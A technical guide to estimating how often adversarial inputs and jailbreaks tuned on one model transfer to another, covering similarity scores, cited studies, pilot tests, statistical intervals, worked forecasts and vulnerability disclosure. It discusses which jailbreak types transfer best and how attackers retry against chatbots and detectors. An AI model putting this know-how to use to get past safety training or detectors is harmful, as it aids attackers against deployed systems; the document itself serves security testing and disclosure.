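Averaging the cosine over a few hundred inputs gives one score for the pair. Both models must receive the inputs in the same form, which is usually true of pixels but often not of text. A language model first turns each word fragment into a list of numbers and its gradients are taken with respect to those numbers, so the gradients of two models that use different lists can't be compared directly. The cosine also doesn't measure margins or how the gradient changes away from the unaltered input, and it predicted transfer poorly for the convolutional networks that Dhawan tested.

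Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' internal numbers instead. The tester runs the same n inputs through both models, records the activations at one layer of each, and subtracts every unit's average over the inputs. For the source, the tester then fills in an n by n table, K, in which the entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. The entry is large and positive if the two inputs strongly activate the same units. A table M does the same for the target, and CKA in its simplest form is the cosine between the two tables:

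CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ M_ij²)

Suppose each model has a single unit, and the source's unit takes the values 1, 0 and −1 on three photographs. A target with the values −1, 0 and 1 has the same table, so its CKA with the source is 1. A target with the values 1, −1 and 0 has a CKA of 0.25.

CKA requires activations from both models but no gradients, and the two layers may differ in width. Providers of hosted models rarely reveal activations, so an outsider usually can't compute it. Two weaknesses also follow from the formula. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the score, so the rotated twin networks of Gupta and colleagues would score 1, even though an attack on one twin's activations affects the other no more than random noise does. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most on ordinary inputs. Two models could therefore score high while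 differing completely in directions that ordinary inputs hardly use, and an attack may push a model in one of those directions.

The overlap of nearest neighbours is a coarser measure. For each input, the tester lists the k other inputs whose activations are closest to it in the source, and then does the same for the target. If G_s and G_t are the sets of all input-and-neighbour pairs in the two models, the score is

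overlap = |G_s ∩ G_t| / |G_s ∪ G_t|

or the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. With k = 100, two models that agree on 50 of each input's neighbours score 50/150, or 0.33, and a score of 0.5 requires agreement on about 67. Among 10,000 inputs, chance alone would produce agreement on about one neighbour and a score of 0.005.

Computing the overlap requires the same access as computing CKA, and rotation doesn't affect either measure. The overlap discards all distances, so it doesn't measure how close an input is to the point where the model's answer changes. If it is computed on harmless requests, it also misses most of how safety training changes a model's handling of harmful ones.

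Attacks from A to B often succeed at a different rate than attacks from B to A. None of the three scores can show which rate is higher, because each score is the same in both directions.

### Twenty language models and 10,329 prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the largest test of such a score on language models, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They later presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026). They compared 20 openly released chat models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights: seven from the Llama family, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen.

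The attacks came from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, which applies 33 jailbreak methods to 313 forbidden requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 1, for a fully helpful and harmful one. Angell and colleagues define a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores. They counted a prompt as successful on a target model if at least one of its ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

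Nobody tuned these prompts to the model that served as the source, so the study doesn't measure transfer in the strict sense. It measures whether a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. For that, Angell and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target

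Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source gives no information about the target, and 1 means that every success on the target had a higher strength on the source than every failure.

The AUROC measures how well strength on the source ranks prompts by success on the target, and it can be very different from the transfer rate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 prompts succeed on the source. On target A, only the 20 prompts with the highest strength on the source succeed. The AUROC is 1, but only 5% of the 400 transfer. On target B, 800 prompts succeed, and their success is unrelated to strength on the source. The AUROC is 0.5, but 80% of the 400 transfer. A high AUROC helps a security team decide which known prompts to try first, but it doesn't show how many will work.

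To compare the models' representations, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and computed the neighbour overlap with k = 100. They used the activations at the end of each prompt, four fifths of the way through the network. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but the overlap is the same in both directions and they averaged the AUROC over both, which leaves 190 distinct results.

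No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so a low overlap is no reason to assume a target is safe. The relation between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama, so it may partly reflect common origin.

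The finding about very similar models also rests on few cases, because an overlap above 0.5 was rare. The researchers chose the depth at which they measured activations because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the score look somewhat more predictive than it is. The relation between the score and transfer is likely to be weaker for new models.

Angell and colleagues also found that training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made their representations more alike and increased jailbreak transfer. This is evidence that similar representations are a cause of transfer. But imitation also changes a model's behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

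In the 2026 version, prompts that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. The gap may also arise partly because some of the smaller models probably can't read the ciphers. In either case, a forecaster shouldn't use a transfer rate measured with one type of prompt to predict transfer for another.

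### Weaker results for image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a link between CKA and transfer among 20 convolutional networks, including AlexNet and several sizes of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and RegNet. They averaged CKA over all pairs of layers. The scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 (mean 0.45, standard deviation 0.05), which left little variation for explaining differences in transfer. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 but didn't improve the results.

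The researchers then computed four kinds of correlation between similarity and the success of transferred attacks, separately for each source network and each attack. AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed some sign of a relation, while the ResNets and RegNets showed none. No attack had a consistent correlation across all networks. Some coefficients exceeded 0.8, but the researchers found no matching pattern when they plotted the data. For attacks from AlexNet, success rates on the different targets varied by only 7 points, so a high coefficient there could come from small differences.

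A decision tree, which predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, seemed to do much better on black-box attacks. Klause and Bunzel gave it the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, trained it on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. For black-box attacks, it predicted the rate to within one percentage point for 74% of the pairs when the attack was untargeted and 96% when it was targeted. For all attacks together, it came that close for only 8% and 4% of the pairs, and it did worse than guessing the average rate every time.

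The tree may predict transfer well for black-box attacks without relying much on similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies a network, and every target in the test also appeared with other sources in the training data. If a target's rate hardly depends on the source, the tree only has to memorise one rate per target. A fairer test would train the tree without any of the pairs that involve a given network, then predict those pairs. The same precaution applies to any formula fitted to measured transfer rates and intended for use on a new model.

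The success rates are also puzzling. Direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, but most transferred attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, which gives a retained share above 100%. One common many-step attack transferred more often when it aimed for a chosen wrong answer (75%), which is normally harder, than when any wrong answer would do (46%). These figures may not measure transfer the way other studies do, so the lack of correlation is only weak evidence against CKA.

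In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024), Dale, Qiu and colleagues compared five image backbones on three datasets. They projected the output of two backbones onto one low-dimensional map and measured the distance between the two sets of points. This distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the target's accuracy under a transferred one-step attack, and a straight-line fit explained 32% of the variation.

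Dale and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between similar models, but their results may show the opposite. They first define a successful attack as one that leaves the target with low accuracy, but later interpret high accuracy as success. Under their first definition, a negative correlation means that attacks worked better between less similar models. The paper presents the method as suitable for black-box models, but the method requires the target backbone's output vectors, which a service that returns only a label doesn't provide.

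Similarity scores predict transfer better between closely related models. In the compressed brain-signal networks, for example, gradient cosines nearly matched the retained shares. For separately developed models, the evidence doesn't support converting a similarity score into a transfer rate.

### Running a pilot

A pilot measures the transfer rate directly. The tester uses the inventory to pick several public models that a capable attacker would plausibly use as sources, starting with the target's closest relatives. Similarity scores can help rank the remaining candidates, but a low score shouldn't exclude a model from the pilot.

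One source should have no known relation to the target. Suppose inputs from a source with the same backbone fool the target 17% of the time. If inputs from the unrelated source fool it 16% of the time, the shared backbone probably contributed little. The comparison works best with a single target, because testing one set of inputs on a related and an unrelated target would confuse the effect of relatedness with how easy each target is to fool.

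The tester should draw the original inputs at random from the kind of material the target handles in use. One altered version per original is better than many versions of a few, because versions of the same original tend to succeed or fail together. Before seeing any result from the target, the tester writes down the type of attack, the limit on the alteration, the number of tries and the rule for success. Adjusting the attack afterwards would partly tune it to the target.

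Before trying the inputs on the target, the tester reloads the saved files and runs them on the source again. An alteration that worked during optimisation can disappear when software rounds the pixel values or compresses the image. Without this check, the tester could conclude that the target resisted the attack when the file was damaged.

The target then receives the original and altered versions of every input, and the same person or program judges its responses to both. In one possible pilot, the tester prepares 150 altered inputs. The source fails on 120 of the saved files. The target handles the original versions of 100 of those 120 correctly, but fails on 17 of the 100 once they are altered. The transfer rate is therefore 17%, counting only inputs that the source fails on when altered and that the target handles correctly in their original form.

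Testing a language model requires several tries per prompt, because its answers to the same prompt can score very differently. When Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt, nearly one prompt in five had one answer that scored 0 and another that scored 1, the lowest and highest possible scores. But ten answers to each of 100 prompts are still a sample of 100 prompts, not 1,000.

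### How much a count can show

If another tester repeated the pilot with 100 new inputs, the count would probably not be exactly 17 again. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count. For a measured rate p from n inputs, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 17 successes in 100, the interval runs from about 11% to 26%. A forecast of 20% would fit this result, while a forecast of 40% would not. With 68 successes in 400, the measured rate is the same and the interval narrows to between 14% and 21%, so halving the width takes about four times as many inputs.

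The comparison with the unrelated source is also uncertain. If that source produced 5 successes in 100, its interval would run from about 2% to 11%. The measured rates would differ by 12 points, but two pilots of this size can't establish whether the true difference is nearer 4 points or 20.

If there are no successes in 100 trials, the 3/n rule used for the speech recognisers puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The upper end of the Wilson interval is higher, at 3.7%, because it allows for error on both sides. Both limits apply only to that source and attack, on inputs of the same kind. An attack that barely works on its own source could easily have no successes on a target that a better attack would defeat.

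### Why several sources are better than many inputs

The Wilson interval accounts for random variation in which inputs were drawn, but not for the choice of source model, because every input in the count comes from the same one. When estimating how well attacks transfer from a certain kind of model, each source model counts as one sample, however many inputs the tester makes with it.

Suppose the true transfer rates from the plausible sources average 20% and have a standard deviation B of 10 percentage points. With S sources and m inputs from each, the standard error of the estimated average is roughly

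√( B²/S + p(1 − p)/(S · m) )

where p is the average rate. One source with 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of 10.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of source. Ten sources with 100 inputs each give 3.4 points for the same 1,000 tests. Even a million inputs from one source could not bring the error below 10 points.

Testing several source systems also shows how much transfer rates differ, which matters because attackers can choose their source. Transfer to a target might average 20% but reach 60% from one source. When a tester measures ten sources, the highest rate is partly luck, so the tester should measure that source again with fresh inputs before reporting its rate.

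### Whether anyone can predict a single input

A pilot measurement estimates an average transfer rate. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue that this average is of little use to an attacker who must not fail, because that attacker needs to know whether one particular input will work. They argue that this is practically impossible to predict without the target's weights, and conclude that transfer is much less dangerous than people think.

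One argument that an attacker can't fully predict transfer starts from the definition of success. An altered input defeats the target only if one of the target's decision boundaries separates it from the original, so predicting the outcome requires knowing where that boundary runs near that input. The training data determine the boundary only where there are enough examples. Elsewhere, it depends largely on the random numbers used to start training, which an attacker can't know.

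To test this, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 networks of the same design, VGG-19, on the same small colour photographs, CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. They used two networks as sources and the other 100 as targets. From each source, they made 10,000 altered images, 100 versions of each of 100 photographs, using the same attack settings for matching versions from the two sources. They tried every version on every target and counted how often matching versions had the same result.

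The two sources agreed in 80% of cases when any wrong answer counted and in 82% when the attack required a particular wrong answer. Most of this agreement came from alterations that fooled no target. Without those, the figures fell to 27% and 14%. Katzir and Elovici infer that an attacker can't use a model in the laboratory to predict what an input will do to the real target, even when the two models share the same design and training data.

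Their other experiments support this. On handwritten digits, alterations tuned to one convolutional network fooled an average of 8 of 100 other networks of the same design, but 74 of 100 random forests. The correlation between an alteration's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24, so testing on one kind of target was a poor guide to the other.

Despite the low agreement, one source's result could still help predict the other's. For example, the 80% and 27% figures could both come from 1,000 cases in which both sources succeed 74 times, only the first succeeds 100 times, only the second succeeds 100 times, and neither succeeds 726 times. The sources agree in 800 of the 1,000 cases, but both succeed in only 74 of the 274 where at least one does. On these counts, the second source succeeds in 43% of the cases where the first does and 12% of the cases where it doesn't,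 so it is more than three times as likely to succeed when the first does.

The attack also made transfer unusually hard to predict. It moves along the source model's decision boundary and produces alterations that barely cross it. Boundary measurements by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such alterations transfer less reliably than larger ones. In an earlier experiment with the same design as the one on the 102 networks, Katzir and Elovici found an average transfer rate of 36%. Hwang and colleagues measured about twice that rate between retrained copies, but they used a stronger attack and different models.

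Katzir and Elovici found that the chance of transfer depended strongly on the original image. Among the digits, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.02 between altered versions of the same digit, compared with 0.18 over all versions of all digits. Someone who knows how often a few versions of an image transfer can therefore make a fair guess about the rest. The difference was proportionally smaller for the colour photographs, 0.19 compared with 0.45.

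Later work, including the deepfake detector study, has made average transfer rates easier to predict, but single outcomes remain uncertain. A forecaster can estimate a single prompt's chance of success somewhat better from its strength on the source or, for optimised strings, from the push away from refusal that Ball and colleagues measured.

These results indicate how likely a single prompt is to transfer. Differences between the 33 jailbreak methods may also explain some of the ranking that Angell and colleagues measured. If role-playing prompts usually work and ciphers usually don't, a prompt's strength on the source model can separate the two groups without helping much to predict which of two prompts of the same type will transfer better.

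Katzir and Elovici are therefore right that a forecaster can't guarantee whether one input will succeed on an unseen target. How much this uncertainty protects a system depends on what happens to an attacker whose attempt fails. In their example, even an 80% chance of success is too risky for a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition. Someone who sends prompts to a chatbot can often try another after a refusal, and doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

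## Writing the estimate, with three worked cases

An inventory of shared parts and a few measured rates don't yet make a forecast that somebody else can use and check. To get there, a forecaster works through six steps:

1. Name the event.
2. Find the closest class of relatives for which researchers have measured transfer.
3. Adjust for the type of attack and its path through the target.
4. Widen the range for whatever is unknown.
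5. Run a pilot if the target is available.
6. Revise the estimate with the result.

### From the event to a range

The event should be specific enough that two people who check it would agree on whether it happened. "The attack works on our chatbot" is too vague. A better version is "a text string tuned to the public base model, added to a HarmBench request that our chatbot refuses in its plain form, gets a useful harmful answer on the first try". The event should name the set of requests because some are easier to attack than others on the same model, as Ball and colleagues found. It should also state the target's settings. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a paper on optimised text attacks, switched off the randomness in its targets' answers and limited each answer to 256 tokens. A product that gives longer, partly random answers may have a different rate.

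The event being forecast should also match what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of optimising them. A forecast for optimised images would not have covered these inputs.

The closest measured class is the group of pairs that share the same parts as the pair in question and faced the same type of attack. If no group matches on both, the forecaster can use one group that matches the shared parts and another that matches the attack, and give a range that covers both. The type of attack can matter as much as how closely the systems are related. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, inputs tuned to one ResNet-50 succeeded against the same Vision Transformer between 7.5% and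 46.3% of the time, depending on the attack.

Adjusting for the path means leaving out shared parts that the attack never passes through. If the predicted event concerns a whole system, it also means multiplying by the chance that a successful answer gets past the filters.

An estimate needs a wider range when facts are missing, because an average can hide the uncertainty. For the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues, the transfer rate under CW-EOT could be about 30% or about 9%, depending on the pretraining. If the pretraining is unknown, weighting the two figures equally gives about 20%, but the true rate is probably near one of them. It is more useful to report both figures and state that the rate depends on the pretraining.

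A range also needs a stated probability. A forecaster who gives a 90% range expects the true rate to fall outside it one time in ten. If the true rate turns out to be outside eight of 20 such ranges, the forecaster has been making them too narrow.

### One revision, worked through

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to write down an uncertain rate. It is a curve over all rates from 0 to 100%, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape. They act like a record of a successes and b failures, so the mean is a / (a + b). After a pilot with s successes and f failures, the revised curve is

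Beta(a + s, b + f)

Suppose the forecaster starts with Beta(3,7), which has a mean of 3/10, or 30%, and a 90% range of about 10% to 55%. The pilot tries 20 altered inputs whose originals the target handled correctly, and 2 succeed. Adding 2 successes and 18 failures gives Beta(5,25), with a mean of 5/30, or 17%, and a 90% range of about 7% to 29%. The new mean is closer to the pilot's 10% than to the original 30% because the pilot has 20 trials and the starting estimate counts as only 10.

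How many trials the starting estimate should count as is a judgement, and it affects the answer:

| Starting estimate, mean 30% | Counts as | Mean after 2 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.9, 2.1) | 3 trials | 13% |
| Beta(3, 7) | 10 trials | 17% |
| Beta(30, 70) | 100 trials | 27% |

Choosing Beta(30,70) amounts to claiming as much knowledge of this pair as 100 trials on it would give, which measurements on other people's models rarely justify. The spread of rates among comparable pairs is a better guide. If those rates have a mean p and a standard deviation d, then

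a + b = p(1 − p) / d² − 1

With p = 0.3 and a spread of 14 percentage points, a + b is about 10. With a spread of 20 points, it is about 4, so the pilot gets more weight.

The forecaster should fix a and b before seeing the pilot's result, and the pilot must count the same event as the starting estimate.

### A detector with the same backbone as a public model

The bank in the inventory example knows that its deepfake detector is a ResNet-34, but doesn't know what data it was trained on or how it was pretrained. The bank wants to know how often an image tuned with AutoAttack against a public ResNet-34 detector would get past its own. The estimate covers only fakes that the bank's detector catches before they are altered. Each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, and each image is submitted once.

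The closest class is the same-backbone pairs in the study by Mamede and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, these pairs averaged rates of 21% to 32%, depending on the backbone, while most combinations of different backbones averaged 15% or less. The detectors also shared their pretraining in nearly half of the same-backbone pairs.

Three assumptions turn these averages into a forecast for the bank:

- Assumption: the bank's detector is as likely to share the public model's pretraining as the detectors in the study were.
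- Assumption: a commercial detector catches fakes by a wider margin than the study's often weak detectors did, which lowers the rate somewhat.
- Assumption: single pairs vary more than group averages, so the range should extend well beyond 21% to 32% on both sides.

Beta(3,9) is a reasonable summary, with a mean of 25% and a 90% range of about 8% to 47%. If the bank then runs a pilot in which 17 of 100 images get through, the estimate becomes Beta(20,92), with a mean of 18% and a range of about 12% to 24%.

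A forecast for CW-EOT would have to be made from scratch, because it depends more on pretraining and training data, and the bank has no information about either.

### A private fine-tune of an open-weight language model

A company has fine-tuned an open-weight language model and kept its version private. An attacker optimizes text strings against the public base model, then tries each string once on the private version. The forecast success rate is the success rate of a direct attack multiplied by the share of that rate retained after transfer.

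| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a direct attack on the private version | 50% | 70% | Assumption |
| Retained share | 30% | 60% | Assumption |
| Transfer rate | 15% | 42% | 0.50 × 0.30 and 0.70 × 0.60 |

Nobody has measured either quantity for this model. In tests of lightly fine-tuned chat models on the HarmBench requests, Tan and colleagues found that the comparable share was 30% to 59% with one attack and 42% to 78% with another. The assumed range of 30% to 60% therefore suits an attack like the first. If the share were 78%, the upper end of the estimate would rise to 55%.

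The range of 15% to 42% comes from multiplying the two lowest figures together and the two highest together. If the quantities were independent and every value in each range equally likely, 90% of the products would fall between about 18% and 37%. But extra safety training could easily lower both quantities, so the wider range is safer.

A fine-tune that includes a defence may need a different forecast. *Snare* reports that strings tuned to base models failed on LoRA versions that the researchers had built to defeat optimised attacks. Strings tuned to the defended versions also failed on them, so the direct rate was low too. An ordinary customer-service fine-tune has no such defence, but if an outsider can't rule one out, the lower end of the forecast should drop to about zero.

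The company itself has the weights, so it can attack its own model directly and replace the first assumption with a measurement. It can drop the second assumption once it tries strings tuned to the base model.

### Another developer's model with unknown parts

The target is now a hosted chatbot from another developer, who hasn't disclosed its design, training data, safety training or filters. The attacker tunes a text string against an open model, then tries it on the chatbot once per request.

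Published rates for this situation vary widely. *TAO-Attack* tuned one string to Vicuna-7B and reports success on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026), which generates such strings from a learned distribution, reports 45% in a test on closed OpenAI models, 23 points above the better of two earlier configurations with the same number of samples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that attacks tuned to open models do not transfer reliably to proprietary ones. The paper estimates how much weight a model gives to each part of a prompt when judging the user's intent. For one common attack, the added string's importance fell from 63% on the source to 35% on the target, which made the harmful request easier to recognize.

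A forecaster could express this with Beta(1,4), which has a mean of 20% and a 90% range of about 1% to 53%. The distribution's shape is an assumption, and so is giving the 82% little weight because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. The evidence for the 20% mean is only slightly stronger than for 5% or 40%, so the mean is a poor basis for planning.

A test would improve this estimate far more than further reading. Suppose testers choose 60 requests that the chatbot refuses in plain form, add the string, and get 3 answers that are both harmful and useful. The estimate becomes Beta(4,61), with a mean of 6% and a range of about 2% to 12%. The 60 trials outweigh the starting estimate, which counted as only five. The result still covers only one string from one source, and it stops applying when the developer updates the chatbot.

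### Wording the result

"The attack transfers" is true if one altered image in a thousand fools the target, and equally true if 900 do. A reader can't tell which models the writer tested, how often, or when. A usable sentence for the bank's pilot would be:

> On 1 October 2026, 17 of 100 fake images altered with AutoAttack to fool public detector A (version 1.2), with a perturbation limit of 8/255, got past detector B (version 3.0). Each altered image was submitted once, and B had caught all 100 fakes in their unaltered form.

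Real advisories often lack this detail. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a note from a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. It reports that nearly identical wording worked on all of them, but gives no success rates, number of tries or model versions. Its text lists DeepSeek as affected, but its vendor table marks it "Not Affected". In a statement included in the note, DeepSeek calls the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, so the "Not Affected" status probably reflects a dispute over what counts as a vulnerability.

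This is partly due to the format. Cullen explains in the machine-readable version of another CERT/CC note that these notes mainly identify vendors, not specific products, and support only the statuses "known affected" and "known not affected". A transfer rate of 17% fits neither status, so it has to go in the free text.

The readers of a security advisory have to decide whether to act. They need to know which products may be at risk and whether anyone has tested them. The three cases could read:

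- "Images tuned to public detector A got past detector B in 17 of 100 tests on 1 October 2026 (AutoAttack, one submission each). Other ResNet-34 detectors may be at risk."
- "Strings tuned to open model P may work on private fine-tunes of P. Estimate on 1 October 2026, one try per request: 15% to 42%, from assumed figures. Test your own version."
- "We do not know whether strings tuned to open model R work on chatbot S. Estimate on 1 October 2026, one try per request: 1% to 53%. Nobody has tested S."

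An evaluation report should let another tester repeat the work or replace an assumption, so it gives the calculation as well:

- "Starting estimate for A to B: Beta(3,9), from same-backbone pairs in a study of 60 detectors. Pilot on 1 October 2026: 17 successes in 100 AutoAttack images, one submission each. Revised mean: 18%."
- "P to its private fine-tune, optimised strings, one try, 1 October 2026: direct success of 50% to 70% times a retained share of 30% to 60% gives 15% to 42%. We assumed all four figures and ran no trials."
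- "R to S, optimised strings, one try, 1 October 2026: Beta(1,4), a judgement based on published tests of other chatbots. We ran no trials and will replace this estimate after a test on 60 requests."

A threat model describes what attackers could do and what the defence must withstand. The attacker in it picks the source and tries again after a failure, so the rate for a single try is only where it begins:

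- "AutoAttack images from detector A alone beat B in 17 of 100 single tries on 1 October 2026. Assume that an attacker with many public detectors and unlimited submissions gets most fakes past B."
- "The attacker has P's weights and prepares strings offline. As of 1 October 2026, plan for 42% success on the first try against our fine-tune, and for more after repeated tries."
- "As of 1 October 2026, assume that a persistent attacker can find a string, tuned to R or another open model, that works on S. The single-try estimate of 1% to 53% is too uncertain to count as protection."

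### Common errors

Low transfer from one source doesn't show that the target is "robust", because the result describes only that source-target pair. In the detector study, the average rate from a single source was at most 20%, but a pool of sources reached 64%. Calling the target robust would also require testing a direct attack and inputs from several other sources.

A forecaster who lists a model in the inventory only as "Llama" or "ResNet", with no size, version or parent model, is using the family name as a measure of kinship. A forecaster who had written only "Llama 2" would have given the same estimate for fine-tunes of the 7B and 13B models, but Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded 38% of the time on the former and 1% on the latter.

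Published successes are a poor guide to the typical case because researchers have an incentive to lead with their best figure. Someone who quotes the 82% from *TAO-Attack* but omits its low rates on newer models is reporting only one of four targets. The usual sign of this is a single percentage with no date or list of the other targets. New attacks can also look better than they are. When Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred image attacks under the same settings, some newer ones failed to beat established ones, which suggests that earlier papers had not always compared them fairly.

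A low transfer rate for an existing adversarial input doesn't show how the target will fare against an input tuned to its own answers. Some forecasts assume that the attacker will keep using the same input, so they have no expiry date or count a block on known strings as a fix. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods can fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries and no access to its weights. An attacker can also have one language model write jailbreaks for another while a third judges the results. However, Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no method without access to the weights produces universal jailbreaks for large frontier models.

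### Testing descendants and tracing shared parts

A company that fine-tunes a public model can attack the resulting model directly, so it doesn't have to rely on a transfer forecast. It should test the version that customers use, including any compression and filters. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a quantised model inherits the original's vulnerabilities and can have new ones. They also note that a filter built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. The filter therefore needs its own row in the inventory.

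The company should test before release, then again after every update to its own model and whenever somebody publishes a new attack on the base model. An evaluation describes a model at one moment and may, in the words of Vassilev and colleagues, "underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

When researchers find a flaw in a shared part, the company needs to search its inventory for the products that contain it. Suppose it has 40 products and the flaw is in a public image encoder. Twelve products contain the encoder, 24 don't, and for four the entry is empty. Nine of the twelve accept images from outside, and developers retrained the encoder in two of those nine. The company tests the seven with the original weights first, then the two with retrained weights. The three that never receive outside images can wait. The four with an empty entry need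 prompt attention, because any of them might belong with the seven.

Official guidance increasingly recommends keeping the records that make such a search possible. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a foundation model's vulnerabilities can affect a wide range of products built on it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that pre-trained models may already be compromised. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* assigns its principles to different groups in the supply chain and notes that one organisation may belong to several. A company that fine-tunes a model and runs it as a service would probably count as both a developer and a system operator. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, the code says both groups should have a policy for receiving vulnerability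 reports. It also says organisations should justify and document any decision to use a poorly documented model.

The European standards body ETSI has since published a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain over a system's whole life. Organisations still have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, a question Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

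Somebody who finds a working attack on a fine-tuned model should also try it on the base model. If it works there, other models derived from that base are probably at risk, and the base model's developer needs to know. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, and that many existing channels demand overly broad confidentiality agreements. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would assess each report and pass it on to every affected party. Transfer estimates could help the clearinghouse decide whom to warn first.

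In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre examine how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure suits AI safeguards. They support public programmes for reporting ways to bypass them. But they also warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*).

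When a flaw affects several developers, they should all hear about it early enough to respond before publication. CERT/CC notified five of the seven vendors in its table on 6 March 2025, seven weeks before it published the note. It gave Meta 38 days' notice and X 17.
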